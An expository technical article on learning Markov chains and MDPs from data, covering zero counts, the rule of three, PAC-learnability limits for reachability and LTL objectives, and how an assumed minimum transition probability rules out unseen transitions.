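# Assuming a minimum transition probability when learning Markov models from data

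## What a count of zero shows about a learned Markov model

When researchers learn a Markov model from data, they sometimes assume a minimum transition probability, usually written p_min. This is a known lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. The assumption is common in verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving whether a system meets a requirement, such as eventually reaching a goal or never entering a dangerous state. It helps researchers tell whether a transition is absent from the data because it is impossible or because it is rare and there is little data.

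### Learning a Markov model by counting

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. For example, an operator might inspect a machine every hour and find it normal, degraded or failed. A normal machine usually stays normal but occasionally becomes degraded. A degraded machine may recover, as when an overheated part cools, or it may fail, and a failed machine stays failed until someone replaces it. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent also chooses an action in each state, such as running the machine or servicing it. Each state-action pair (a state together with an action taken in it) has its own probability distribution over next states.

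Some questions about such a model depend on the transition probabilities, while others depend only on which transitions exist. The support of a state-action pair is the set of next states with probability above zero. Drawing all the supports as arrows, without probabilities, gives the transition graph. A set of states is closed if no arrow leads out of it. The failed state forms a closed set by itself. The corresponding notion in an MDP is the end component, a set of states that are connected to one another and that the system can stay in forever under some choice of actions. Reachability is the probability of ever entering a given set of states.

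To learn the model, the operator counts. Suppose she runs four machines until each of them fails, and writes down every hourly step:

| State now | Next: normal | Next: degraded | Next: failed | Steps observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 960 | 40 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Degraded | 36 | 160 | 4 | 200 |

*On Learning Markov Chains* (Hao, Orlitsky and Pichapati, 2018) uses N_ij for the number of times state j directly follows state i, and N_i for the number of steps that start in state i. The plain estimate of the transition probability is N_ij divided by N_i. This gives 0.96, 0.04 and 0 for the normal state, and 0.18, 0.80 and 0.02 for the degraded state. The troublesome entry is the zero count in the top row, which means that in 1,000 hours no normal machine failed without degrading first.

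An estimated transition probability of 0.04 is probably slightly off, which a modeller can tolerate, but an estimate of 0 removes the transition from the graph. If that transition can in fact occur, the model is wrong about what the system can do. Hao and colleagues point out that the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the error, then becomes infinite because the model assigns zero probability to something that happens.

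Anyone who wants guarantees therefore works with ranges instead of single estimates. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes this approach in statistical model checking, which verifies systems by simulating them. The method samples the state-action pairs, computes a confidence interval for every transition, and uses the intervals to calculate lower and upper bounds on the reachability. A fixed rule computes each confidence interval from the data, and the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − delta, whatever that value is. Delta is the error tolerance, the allowed probability of being wrong. The aim is a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee, which means that the result is within epsilon of the truth with probability at least 1 − delta.

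### The largest probability that fits a zero count

How likely could a sudden failure be, after 1,000 hours without one? Call its probability p. A normal machine gets through one hour without a sudden failure with probability 1 − p, and through n such hours with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising the clean record becomes. Values of p that would produce such a record with probability below delta drop out, and the largest value that survives solves

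(1 − p)^n = delta, which gives p = 1 − delta^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small first trials of medical treatments, where the absence of side effects in a few patients can easily be mistaken for proof of safety. For the machine, with n = 1,000 and delta = 0.05, the limit is 0.00299. If the true probability were 0.003, a count of zero like the operator's would occur about one time in twenty.

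For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit simplifies to about ln(1/delta)/n. Since ln 20 is 2.996, the limit at 95% confidence is close to 3/n, which doctors know as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for samples above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Its inventor seems to be unknown, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

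People often misread both the tolerance and the limit. The tolerance of 0.05 describes how often the method gives a misleading result, not the probability that sudden failures exist. Computing that probability requires a prior belief as well as the data. The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate. Regulatory guidance tells drug companies to use the rule of three when they assign a frequency to a side effect first discovered after the trials, but one review warns that the assigned frequency can be higher than the true one.

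Carter and Woolson also use the formula in reverse, to work out how many patients a trial needs. Doctors expect permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients on initial doses of cisplatin, a cancer drug. If seven patients receive a protective treatment alongside it and none of them loses hearing, the rate with the treatment is below 31% at 90% confidence. Seven patients are enough because 31% is a high rate. To lower the limit for sudden failures to one in a million per hour, the operator would need about three million hours in the normal state without a sudden failure, which is about 340 years on a single machine.

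*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) derives the same expression as a lower bound on the number of samples. It uses an MDP with three states, in which the middle state moves to the target with a small probability q and otherwise loops back to itself. Until the learner sees that move, its data are indistinguishable from data generated by an MDP without it. If the system starts by entering the middle state, the learner needs at least ln(delta)/ln(1 − q) samples to see the move with probability 1 − delta. That number grows without bound as q approaches zero, and the learner does not know q, so it cannot tell in advance how many samples are enough.

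Cruder methods give much wider intervals. Meggendorfer and colleagues imagine a possibly loaded die that never lands on one in five throws. With delta = 0.1, they apply Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, and get an interval of 0 to 0.55 for the probability of a one. (A fair die shows no ones in five throws about 40% of the time, so this result is not evidence that the die is loaded.) The upper end equals √(ln(2/delta)/(2n)), where n is the number of throws, because the observed share of ones is zero.

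On the same five throws the exact limit is 1 − 0.1^(1/5), or 0.37. Part of the difference arises because Hoeffding's interval guards against error on both sides; if the exact method splits its tolerance in the same way, the limit rises to 0.45. This two-sided exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Meggendorfer and colleagues prefer for probabilities close to 0 or 1. The rest of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity and does not use the low variance of a rare event's count. This hardly matters with five throws but matters more as data accumulate, because the width of Hoeffding's interval shrinks as 1/√n, while the exact limit shrinks roughly as 1/n. For the operator's 1,000 hours Hoeffding's interval extends to 0.043, about fourteen times the exact limit.

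### Three readings of a missing arrow

Better methods and longer logs lower the upper limit on p, but no finite n brings it to zero. The interval always includes p = 0, since an impossible transition always produces a zero count, and it also includes every positive value below the limit. Doubling the data halves the range, but the transition could still be either impossible or possible but rare.

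A positive observation works differently. Had the log contained one sudden failure in the 1,000 hours, the Clopper-Pearson interval at delta = 0.05 would run from about 0.000025 to 0.0056, and zero would be out. Data can establish that an arrow exists; they cannot establish that it does not. (Even the first half presupposes a clean record. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, mention errors in gene sequencing that fill a sample with rare types that are not really there.)

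A count of zero shows more when the population is finite. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries, so only the remaining 1% could still report one. Observing more steps of the machine doesn't use up a fixed set of cases in this way, because each step is a fresh draw and the next one may be the first sudden failure.

Whether an unobserved transition is possible can determine the answer to a long-run question. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin that has only ever shown tails. The probability of eventually throwing heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it is not.

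If the learned graph has no arrow from normal to failed, sudden failure may be impossible, perhaps because the parts always wear out gradually and every failure passes through the degraded state. Sudden failure may also be possible but unseen. At a rate of one in 5,000 hours, a stretch of 1,000 hours passes without a sudden failure about 82% of the time. Statisticians make the same distinction in tables of counts. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University (2007) define a fixed zero as a cell whose probability is zero, and a sampling zero as a cell with positive probability but no observations.

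An arrow can also be missing from the graph because nobody tried the action. In the log, the operator never serviced a normal machine, so every transition from that state-action pair has a zero count with n = 0. The equation for the limit then gives an interval from 0 to 1, which excludes nothing. A graph that shows only observed transitions looks the same in this case as it does after a thousand uneventful hours, which is a good reason to keep the number of samples next to every zero.

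When a learner has no data on an action, trying the action, if it can, is more useful than statistical estimation. Kueffner and colleagues distinguish a setting in which the learner steers a simulation, choosing actions as it goes and restarting at will, from the batch setting, in which it receives a fixed set of past transitions and can't collect the missing data. Even a learner that steers may not get enough data, because the system may hardly ever enter the state in question. Hao and colleagues show that if the transition probabilities of a Markov chain with k states may be arbitrarily small, the worst-case error in learning the transition matrix, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, stays at log k for every sample size. A modeller who ignored the data and assigned each next state the probability 1/k would have no larger a worst-case error.

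### One named outcome and the whole unseen set

The limit of 3/n holds for a single outcome that the modeller names before looking at the data. The guarantee fails if the modeller first checks which outcomes did not appear and then applies the limit to each of them, because the modeller has then used the data to choose the outcomes.

The rule of three is sound for an outcome chosen before the data are seen, but not when it is applied to whichever outcomes have a count of zero. Suppose a fair die has 300 faces, so that each has probability 1/300, or about 0.0033. After 1,000 throws, the rule puts the upper limit on the probability of an unseen face at 0.003. For a face named in advance, this limit is wrong only if the face never appears, which happens about 3.5% of the time and is within the rule's 5% tolerance for error. But on average between ten and eleven of the 300 faces never appear,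 and the limit is false for every one of them. A modeller who applies the rule to the unseen faces will therefore almost certainly make a false statement.

Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, illustrates the problem with cancer counts. In 2006 New Zealand's health ministry counted 58 new cancer cases among Maori women and girls under 30, covering only 37 of the 75 cancer types it distinguished. For one unseen type named in advance, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% of cases. A limit that holds for all the unseen types at once needs a correction. The usual one divides the tolerance delta by the number k of possible types, so the limit for n cases becomes ln(k/delta)/n, which is nearly 13% with 75 types.

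When k is known, the correction raises the limit only slightly, because the limit depends on k only through its logarithm. For the normal machine, with three possible next states, the limit rises from 0.003 to 0.0041. But k has to be the number of outcomes that could have occurred. Colombi and colleagues, who study samples in which each unit can show several categories at once, warn against correcting only for the categories still unseen. Doing so reintroduces the selection effect, and the interval then covers the true value less often than it should.

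The number of possible outcomes, k, is often unknown. Painsky notes that there are far more than 75 types of cancer. He derives a limit that does not depend on k, using the fact that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to one, so only a few can be large. For 58 observations at delta = 0.05, his formula gives about 9%. This is lower than the limit from the corrected rule of three for 75 types, and it is valid for any number of types.

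All these limits concern the largest single probability among the unseen outcomes. The probability that the next step brings something new is the missing mass, which is the total probability of all next states of a state-action pair that have not yet appeared. An outcome with probability p is still unseen after n samples with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all outcomes. If k outcomes are equally likely, this is (1 − 1/k)^n. For the die with 300 faces, the expected missing mass after 1,000 throws is 0.035, more than ten times the limit for a single named face.

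With more outcomes, the gap between the two quantities becomes extreme. If a state-action pair has a million equally likely next states and is sampled 1,000 times, each unseen next state has probability 0.000001, far below the limit of 0.003. Yet at most 1,000 next states can have appeared, so the unseen ones together hold at least 0.999 of the probability, and the next step will almost certainly lead to one of them. The sample gives some evidence of this, because nearly every outcome in it occurs exactly once, and the Good-Turing method estimates the missing mass from the number of outcomes that occur once.

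## Why one unseen transition can overturn a long-run verdict

A tiny missing mass has little effect over a few steps, but it can reverse the answer when the number of steps is unlimited. Suppose the operator now services every degraded machine immediately, and servicing always returns it to normal. In the model she learned from her log, the normal and degraded states form a closed set, so the probability of ever failing is 0. But if a normal machine fails without warning once in 5,000 hours, the true probability of failure is about 2% within 100 hours, about 81% within a year, and 1 with no time limit.

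Getting the rate of the sudden failure wrong would have mattered much less here than omitting the transition. The computed probability of ever failing is 0 without the transition, but would still have been 1 if the model had included it at half or twice its true rate.

### How the error grows with the number of steps

Let m be an upper bound on the probability that a single step of the real system takes a transition the model lacks. If the model lacks exactly the transitions with zero counts, m can be the largest missing mass of any state-action pair. Assume the model gives the right probabilities for all other steps.

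The resulting error can be bounded with a coupling argument. Suppose the real system and the model run side by side from the same state, with the same rule for choosing actions and the same random draws. At each step, with probability at least 1 − m, the real system takes a transition that the model also contains, and the model takes the same one. The two runs therefore stay identical until the first overlooked transition. The probability that they diverge within H steps is at most 1 − (1 − m)^H, which is at most Hm. A payoff between 0 and 1, such as 1 for reaching a goal within H steps and 0 otherwise, differs between the runs only if they have diverged, and then by at most 1, so the model's expected payoff is off by at most Hm.

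Many learning problems have no fixed horizon but use a discount factor gamma, a number below 1. A reward t steps from now counts gamma^t as much as one now. This is equivalent to the task having a 1 − gamma chance of ending after each step, so it lasts 1/(1 − gamma) steps on average. The expected number of overlooked transitions before the task ends is at most m times that average, so the error is at most m/(1 − gamma) for payoffs scaled between 0 and 1.

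With m = 0.001, a horizon of 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99 both give a bound of 0.1. Neither formula gives a useful bound with no horizon and no discounting. As H grows, 1 − (1 − m)^H approaches 1 for every positive m, and the error in the operator's case is 1.

### Why no sample size is enough without a horizon

More data would make m smaller, but no amount of data fixed in advance makes it small enough for every system. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove this for objectives in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about infinite runs with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". It can require that a car eventually reaches its goal, or that a balanced pole always stays upright. The learner samples an unknown MDP and outputs a policy, a rule for choosing actions. An objective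 is PAC-learnable if one algorithm can give a PAC guarantee in every MDP that its policy satisfies the objective with a probability within epsilon of the best achievable. The number of samples may depend only on epsilon, delta and the numbers of states and actions.

The proof uses two MDPs, each with a start state g, a goal h and a dead end q. An agent that enters h or q never leaves. In g the agent chooses between two actions. In the first MDP, action 1 leads to h with probability p and action 2 leads to q with probability p. In the second MDP, the two actions are swapped. In both MDPs, each action leaves the agent in g with probability 1 − p. An agent that keeps repeating the action that can lead to h reaches h with probability 1, for any p > 0, however small.

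The learner can tell the MDPs apart only by seeing a transition out of g. The chance that N samples include one is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million and N is 10,000, that chance is at most about 1%.

Without one, the data are equally likely in both MDPs. Every policy leaves g sooner or later, and the action it takes at that moment leads to h in one MDP and to q in the other. Its probabilities of reaching h in the two MDPs therefore add up to 1. If epsilon is below one half, no policy comes within epsilon of the optimum in both, so a learner without an informative sample fails at least half the time in at least one of them. Its overall probability of failure there is at least (1 − p)^N / 2, and keeping this below delta requires

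N ≥ ln(2·delta) / ln(1 − p).

For delta = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples when p is 0.001 and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. The number grows without bound as p approaches zero, as does the expression Akshay and colleagues derived for certifying reachability. The two expressions differ only in the factor 2, which arises because a learner that has not seen the transition can still guess and be right half the time.

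The difficulty remains even when the learner can sample any action in any state at will, as Yang and colleagues allow. The lower bound on N also applies unchanged to the safety objective "never reach q". In these two MDPs, every run ends in h or q with probability 1, so this objective has the same probability as "eventually reach h" under every policy.

Yang and colleagues call an LTL objective finitary if a fixed number of steps decides whether a run satisfies it. "The light is on for the next two steps" is finitary, because any two runs that agree on those steps both satisfy it or both violate it. Their general theorem is that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. For every other objective, there is a run that repeats a loop forever and either satisfies the objective, although after any number of loops some other continuation would violate it, or violates the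 objective, although after any number of loops some other continuation would satisfy it. The proof turns this loop into the start region of a larger pair of mirror-image MDPs, in which satisfying the objective again means reaching h.

### A hidden failure in one of two safe-looking options

Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently reached a narrower result at about the same time in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They prove that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety objectives, and they note that the proof can be adapted to reachability. One unlearnable safety objective is enough to prove this, whereas Yang and colleagues construct a counterexample for each non-finitary formula and so find exactly which formulas are learnable.

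The construction by Alur and colleagues is nevertheless closer to the operator's problem. It is like a machine that can stay in its present mode or switch permanently to another. In one MDP, the present mode is safe and the other fails with a small probability at each step. A second MDP swaps the two modes, and a third has no failures. Until a failure occurs, data from either of the first two MDPs look exactly like data from the third. Yet any policy that is nearly optimal in one of the first two almost certainly leads to a failure in the other.

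In the mirror-image MDPs, a learner can keep sampling until the agent leaves g, which eventually happens because p is positive. Here, the informative event is a failure that may be impossible, so the learner could wait forever. If it stops before seeing a failure, its count of zero is inconclusive.

Alur and colleagues also show that accurate probability estimates help little. They adapt an example in which one action keeps the system safe with probability 1. Lowering two transition probabilities from 1 to just below 1 makes a different action optimal, and in the original MDP that action keeps the system safe with probability 0. A learner whose estimates were off by one in a billion could therefore choose the worst possible policy. Discounted rewards avoid this problem because, by a standard result called the simulation lemma, a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model is nearly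 optimal in the real system.

### Experiments with fifteen learning algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms need more samples when the decisive transitions become rarer. They built 15 algorithms by combining five ways of turning an LTL objective into rewards with three standard learning methods (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA). Each algorithm had to reach h in a mirror-image MDP and, in a separate task, reach a goal on a grid with trap cells, where the agent's moves often fail and leave it in place.

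In the mirror-image task, they tested five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. They repeated the training for each of the 105 combinations until they could estimate how often the algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the optimum, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01. On the grid, they varied the probability of a failed move between 0.6 and 0.9 and used 3,540 to 90,000 samples, or up to 150,000 where an algorithm had not yet converged.

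For each p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew, and lowering p shifted the curve towards larger sample sizes. Yang and colleagues say the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate grows exponentially as p falls. But they lowered p by a constant factor from one setting to the next, so growth in proportion to 1/p, the rate in their lower bound, would also look exponential across the settings.

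A user with a fixed budget does not know p, so does not know which curve applies. The experiments illustrate this well but add little support to a theorem that already covers every algorithm. The grid task contains no rare events, since a move succeeds at least one time in ten. All 15 algorithms also work through rewards, and none uses a known lower bound on the transition probabilities.

### What the theorem leaves possible

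The "if" half of the theorem helps with short tasks. A finitary objective reduces to collecting rewards over H steps, a problem for which PAC algorithms exist. The sample bound that Yang and colleagues obtain this way has terms that grow with the third and fourth powers of H, so a long horizon can require too many samples to be practical even though the guarantee still holds.

Discounted objectives are learnable too, although in principle they depend on the whole infinite run. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) explains this with a condition called uniform continuity. An objective satisfies it if, for every epsilon, there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree for H steps have payoffs within epsilon of each other. The learner can then ignore everything after step H, which changes the payoff by at most epsilon.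 With a discount factor of 0.99 and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, all rewards after about 460 steps together contribute less than 0.01. Reachability violates the condition because, for any H, a run that has missed the goal for H steps may enter it at the next step or never. The condition is sufficient for learnability but not necessary, though Yang, Littman and Carbin know of no objective in the earlier literature that is learnable without it.

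An algorithm can also sample for as long as its budget allows, without having to reach a chosen accuracy, and return a policy with whatever epsilon it can justify. Yang and colleagues place a method by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger in this category and point out that the epsilon may turn out to be 1. The guarantee is then still true but carries no information.

An algorithm can also converge to an optimal policy in the limit, with no deadline for doing so. In 2021 Alur and colleagues did not know whether any algorithm does this for all LTL objectives. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) credits Le and colleagues (2024) with the first such method and presents a more direct one. Its algorithm works in stages. In stage k it guesses that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2^k, and it sets both epsilon and delta to 1/2^k. Once the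 guess has fallen below the true minimum, each stage produces a policy within epsilon of optimal with probability at least 1 − delta. Epsilon eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within epsilon of optimal is then exactly optimal. Because the values of delta add up to a finite sum, only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1.

The learner eventually finds an optimal policy and outputs nothing else from then on, but it cannot detect when this has happened. The timing depends on the true minimum probability and the gap between policies, and the learner knows neither. An operator who must decide today whether the machine is safe therefore cannot rely on this guarantee to settle the question.

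To get a PAC guarantee in finite time with no horizon, researchers assume something about the system, such as a minimum transition probability or a known transition graph. Daca and colleagues remarked in 2017 that statistical guarantees for a Markov chain require some information about the chain. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) treats the two impossibility theorems as the formal version of that remark.

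### Whether a deadline or a discount solves the problem

An engineer may object that no machine runs forever, so the impossibility result answers an unrealistic question. The mirror-image MDPs partly support this objection. If p is one in a million and each step takes an hour, even the best policy needs 114 years on average to reach the goal, so a learner that picks the wrong action loses almost nothing of practical value.

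*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) builds this idea into the language used to specify objectives. In its variant of LTL, each temporal operator has a constant probability of expiring at every step. With an expiry probability of 0.1, "eventually reach the goal" means reaching it within a random time window averaging about ten steps. This lets a learner approximate the objective in finite time, and Yang and colleagues later proved such objectives PAC-learnable.

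For tasks that really are short, the objection succeeds. A robot that has 100 steps to cross a room faces an error of at most 100m. Long deployments are harder, because Hm has to be small, not merely finite. The operator's log of 1,000 clean hours limits the rate of sudden failures to 0.003 per hour at 95% confidence. With that value as m, the bound on the error passes 1, and so excludes nothing, after 334 hours. Since the limit after n clean hours is about 3/n, keeping Hm at 0.1 takes a clean record 30 times as long as the deployment itself:

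| Planned operation | Error bound after 1,000 clean hours | Clean hours needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.07 | 720 |
| 1 week | 0.50 | 5,040 |
| 30 days | none below 1 | 21,600 |
| 1 year | none below 1 | 262,800 |

A year of operation therefore requires 30 machine-years of failure-free data. If the question is whether any machine in a fleet will fail, H includes the hours of all the machines.

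This worst-case bound is too pessimistic for many transitions because it assumes the overlooked transition could occur at every step. If the system rarely enters the state where that transition starts, the expected number of visits to that state can replace H. This barely tightens the bound for the operator, since her machine spends about 96% of its time in the normal state.

Discounting avoids large values of H by making late events count for less, and this can change which policy is best. As Palasamudram and colleagues explain, a discounted learner gives a first visit to the goal at step k a value of gamma^k instead of 1. Compare a risky route that reaches the goal after 10 steps with probability 0.9 and a safe route that always reaches it after 100 steps. With gamma = 0.99, the risky route has a value of 0.81 and the safe one 0.37, so the learner chooses the risky route. A deadline of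 50 steps would have the same effect. The safe route ranks first only if gamma exceeds about 0.9988. For m = 0.001, the bound m/(1 − gamma) then rises from 0.1 to more than 0.8, which removes most of the protection against overlooked transitions.

The distortion is more serious when the late event is a failure. With gamma = 0.99, a failure at step 1,000 counts for about 0.00004 times as much as an immediate one. A discounted learner would therefore prefer a machine that is certain to fail at step 1,000 over one that has a 0.001 probability of failing immediately and otherwise never fails. Discounting is appropriate if the task has a constant chance of ending at each step, for example because customers may cancel the service at any time. A gamma chosen only to make learning possible has no such justification.

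More elaborate rewards do not remove the difficulty. Alur and colleagues prove that for some sets of states and actions, no discounted reward picks out the best reachability policies under all transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the entire history. For any reward and discount factor, some transition probabilities make the certain route to the goal so slow that a less certain one scores higher. Average reward per step over an infinite run represents reachability and safety exactly, but it is not PAC-learnable either.

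Some translations into discounted rewards preserve the best policy when gamma is close enough to 1. How close depends on the transition probabilities of the MDP, as Alur and colleagues point out, so a learner that does not know these probabilities cannot choose a suitable gamma.

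## How an assumed minimum probability rules out unseen transitions

The impossibility proofs work by making the decisive transition rarer than the samples can reveal. A known minimum transition probability prevents this. Formally, the learner knows a number p_min > 0 such that for every state s, action a and next state t,

P(t | s, a) = 0 or P(t | s, a) ≥ p_min.

The assumed minimum is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. As Akshay and colleagues point out, it does not apply to impossible transitions, and it does not indicate which transitions are impossible.

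Every finite MDP satisfies this condition for some p_min, because a finite list of positive numbers has a smallest member. The assumption is therefore that the learner knows such a value. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) define the black-box setting as one where the learner can run simulations from the initial state, can see which actions are available, and knows a p_min no higher than the true minimum. If p_min is below the true minimum, the learner needs more samples, but the guarantee still holds.

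Definitions of the assumed minimum vary. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies it to each transition probability divided by the number of actions available in the state, which is the probability of the transition when the learner picks its action at random. If the rarest transition has probability 0.01 and starts in a state with four actions, the assumed minimum can be at most 0.0025 under this definition.

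### When zero is the only value left

After n samples without a given transition, the exact confidence interval for its probability runs from 0 to 1 − delta^(1/n). The floor excludes every value strictly between 0 and p_min. Once the upper limit drops below p_min, 0 is the only value that satisfies both conditions. Rearranging 1 − delta^(1/n) < p_min gives

n > ln(delta) / ln(1 − p_min).

For small p_min, the right-hand side is about ln(1/delta)/p_min. At 95% confidence this is roughly 3/p_min, which is the rule of three solved for the number of samples.

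The same result follows without an interval. If a transition is possible, the probability that it appears in none of the n samples is at most (1 − p_min)^n, and the condition on n makes this smaller than delta.

After 1,000 hours without a sudden failure, the operator's upper limit on the probability of one is 0.00299. If she knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, she can rule out sudden failures after 299 such hours. If the minimum is 0.001, she needs 2,995 hours, so her 1,000 hours are not enough.

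The operator can err only if the transition is possible, and then with probability at most delta. Delta is not the probability that the transition exists. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) blur this distinction in the opening example of *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, where they present 1 − (1 − p_min)^4 as a lower bound on the probability that a set of states has no exit. Their formal lemma is correct, because it bounds the probability that the record shows no exit from a set that has one.

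### From one exit to every successor

The operator may want to know the whole support of a state-action pair, including next states that nobody named in advance. Even if she does not know how many successors there are, there can be at most 1/p_min, because each has probability at least p_min and the probabilities sum to 1.

Each possible successor is still unseen after n samples with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Hence

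Pr(some possible successor is unseen) ≤ (1/p_min) · (1 − p_min)^n.

This is at most delta when n ≥ ln(delta · p_min) / ln(1 − p_min). For delta = 0.01, the two formulas require the following numbers of samples from one state-action pair:

| p_min | To rule out one named exit | To have seen every successor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 11,508 |
| 0.000001 | 4,605,168 | 18,420,672 |

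Most of the increase down the table comes from the factor 1/p_min. Covering all successors instead of one exit adds only a logarithmic term, which doubles the requirement when p_min is 0.01 and quadruples it when p_min is one in a million.

The union bound is nearly exact in the worst case. With 100 equally likely successors and a minimum transition probability of 0.01, the probability that at least one successor is still unseen after 917 samples is about 0.0099. A tighter bound would therefore save almost no samples when the sample size is fixed in advance and only the minimum probability is known.

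With the floor, the missing mass is either 0 or at least p_min, because any unseen successor contributes at least p_min. Its expected value is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all successors. Each factor (1 − p)^n is at most (1 − p_min)^n, and the probabilities p sum to 1, so the expected missing mass is at most (1 − p_min)^n.

For 917 samples and a floor of 0.01, this is just under 0.0001. It is an average over data sets, at most one in a hundred of which miss any transitions, and those miss a total probability of at least 0.01. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c, so dividing the expected value by p_min gives the union bound.

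This gap between 0 and p_min is why the floor helps when the number of steps is unlimited. Without the floor, a learner can at best show that the missing mass m is small, and the error bound Hm still grows with the horizon H. With the floor, a missing mass below p_min must be 0, so Hm is 0 for every H, except in the fraction delta of cases where the learner has missed a successor. The learner still has to control errors in the estimated probabilities separately.

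### Dividing the error tolerance

A guarantee about a whole MDP has to hold for all its state-action pairs together. With N pairs, the simplest method gives each a tolerance of delta/N, and the union bound then keeps the total probability of error below delta. The requirement for each pair becomes

n ≥ ln(delta · p_min / N) / ln(1 − p_min).

N appears only inside the logarithm because each further sample multiplies the chance of missing a transition by at most 1 − p_min. With p_min = 0.01, about 229 extra samples make that chance ten times smaller. For delta = 0.01, a system with 1,000 pairs needs 1,604 samples per pair, compared with 917 for a single pair, and a system with a million pairs needs 2,292. The total number of samples grows slightly faster than N, because every pair needs its own samples and the number per pair also increases with N.

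Ashok and colleagues divide the tolerance, delta, among individual transitions, allowing 1/p_min of them for each state-action pair. Their example has six pairs, a p_min of 0.5 and a delta of 0.1. Each pair could have two successors, so each of the twelve possible transitions receives 0.1/12, or about 0.008. Only one pair actually has two successors, so most of the tolerance goes to pairs with a single successor. As a result, the test for an overlooked exit needs seven samples, only two more than if the learner divided the whole tolerance between the two transitions of the pair with two successors.

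Dividing delta more exactly helps even less. Meggendorfer and colleagues observe that different state-action pairs produce independent samples, so the probabilities of getting each pair right multiply. The tolerance per pair can then rise from delta/N to 1 − (1 − delta)^(1/N). For 1,000 pairs and delta = 0.01, this raises the tolerance by half a percent, and the requirement stays at 1,604 samples.

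When the learner does not know N in advance, Kueffner and colleagues suggest reserving half the tolerance for the first 1,000 states, a quarter for the next 1,000, and so on, so the total never exceeds delta. Daca and colleagues similarly assign a tolerance of delta/2^i to the i-th set of states that looks closed in a simulation run. With a minimum probability of 0.01, each new set then requires about 69 more visits to each of its states than the one before.

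The learner can check its counts at any time, provided it waits for the prescribed n samples before drawing a conclusion. Kueffner and colleagues show that a learner using ordinary confidence intervals can lose the guarantee by recomputing them until they are narrow enough. The counting rule avoids this problem because it can err only if a successor is missing from a pair's first n samples, and the probability of that does not depend on when the learner checks.

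### Limits on the transitions already observed

The floor also gives a lower limit for every transition that appears in the data, since its probability is not zero and so must be at least p_min. For one sudden failure in 1,000 hours, the Clopper-Pearson interval starts at about 0.000025. A floor of 0.001 raises the lower end fortyfold, and this new limit holds with certainty if the floor is correct.

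Because the probabilities of all successors sum to 1, a minimum probability for each one also limits how probable the others can be. If the learner has observed r successors, each has probability at most 1 − (r − 1)p_min. The degraded machine has three observed next states, so with p_min = 0.01 each has probability at most 0.98. All unseen successors together have probability at most 1 − r·p_min. If that is less than p_min, the learner has seen every successor, as when a die with p_min = 1/6 has shown six faces. If p_min is above 0.5, every state-action pair has exactly one successor, and one sample reveals it.

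Kueffner and colleagues use the same reasoning with statistical lower limits, which can be much higher than p_min. Once the lower limits for the observed successors add up to more than 1 − p_min, less than p_min remains for anything else. (Meggendorfer and colleagues give the threshold as p_min instead of 1 − p_min, which appears to be a slip. A sum barely above a floor of 0.01 could leave almost 99% of the probability unaccounted for.)

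This method can reuse intervals the learner has already computed, but whether it needs fewer samples than the counting rule depends on the distribution. Suppose p_min and delta are both 0.01. If every sample has led to the same next state, 460 samples are enough to conclude that it is the only one. When a pair has two or more successors, none of them has probability above 1 − p_min, so the chance that n samples all agree is at most (1 − p_min)^(n − 1). If the samples split evenly between two successors, the lower limits approach one half slowly, and their sum passes 0.99 only after roughly 66,000 samples. The counting rule needs 917 in either case.

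### Declaring a set closed and planning the number of samples

Learners use the assumed minimum probability to justify treating a set of states as closed and to calculate in advance how many samples they need.

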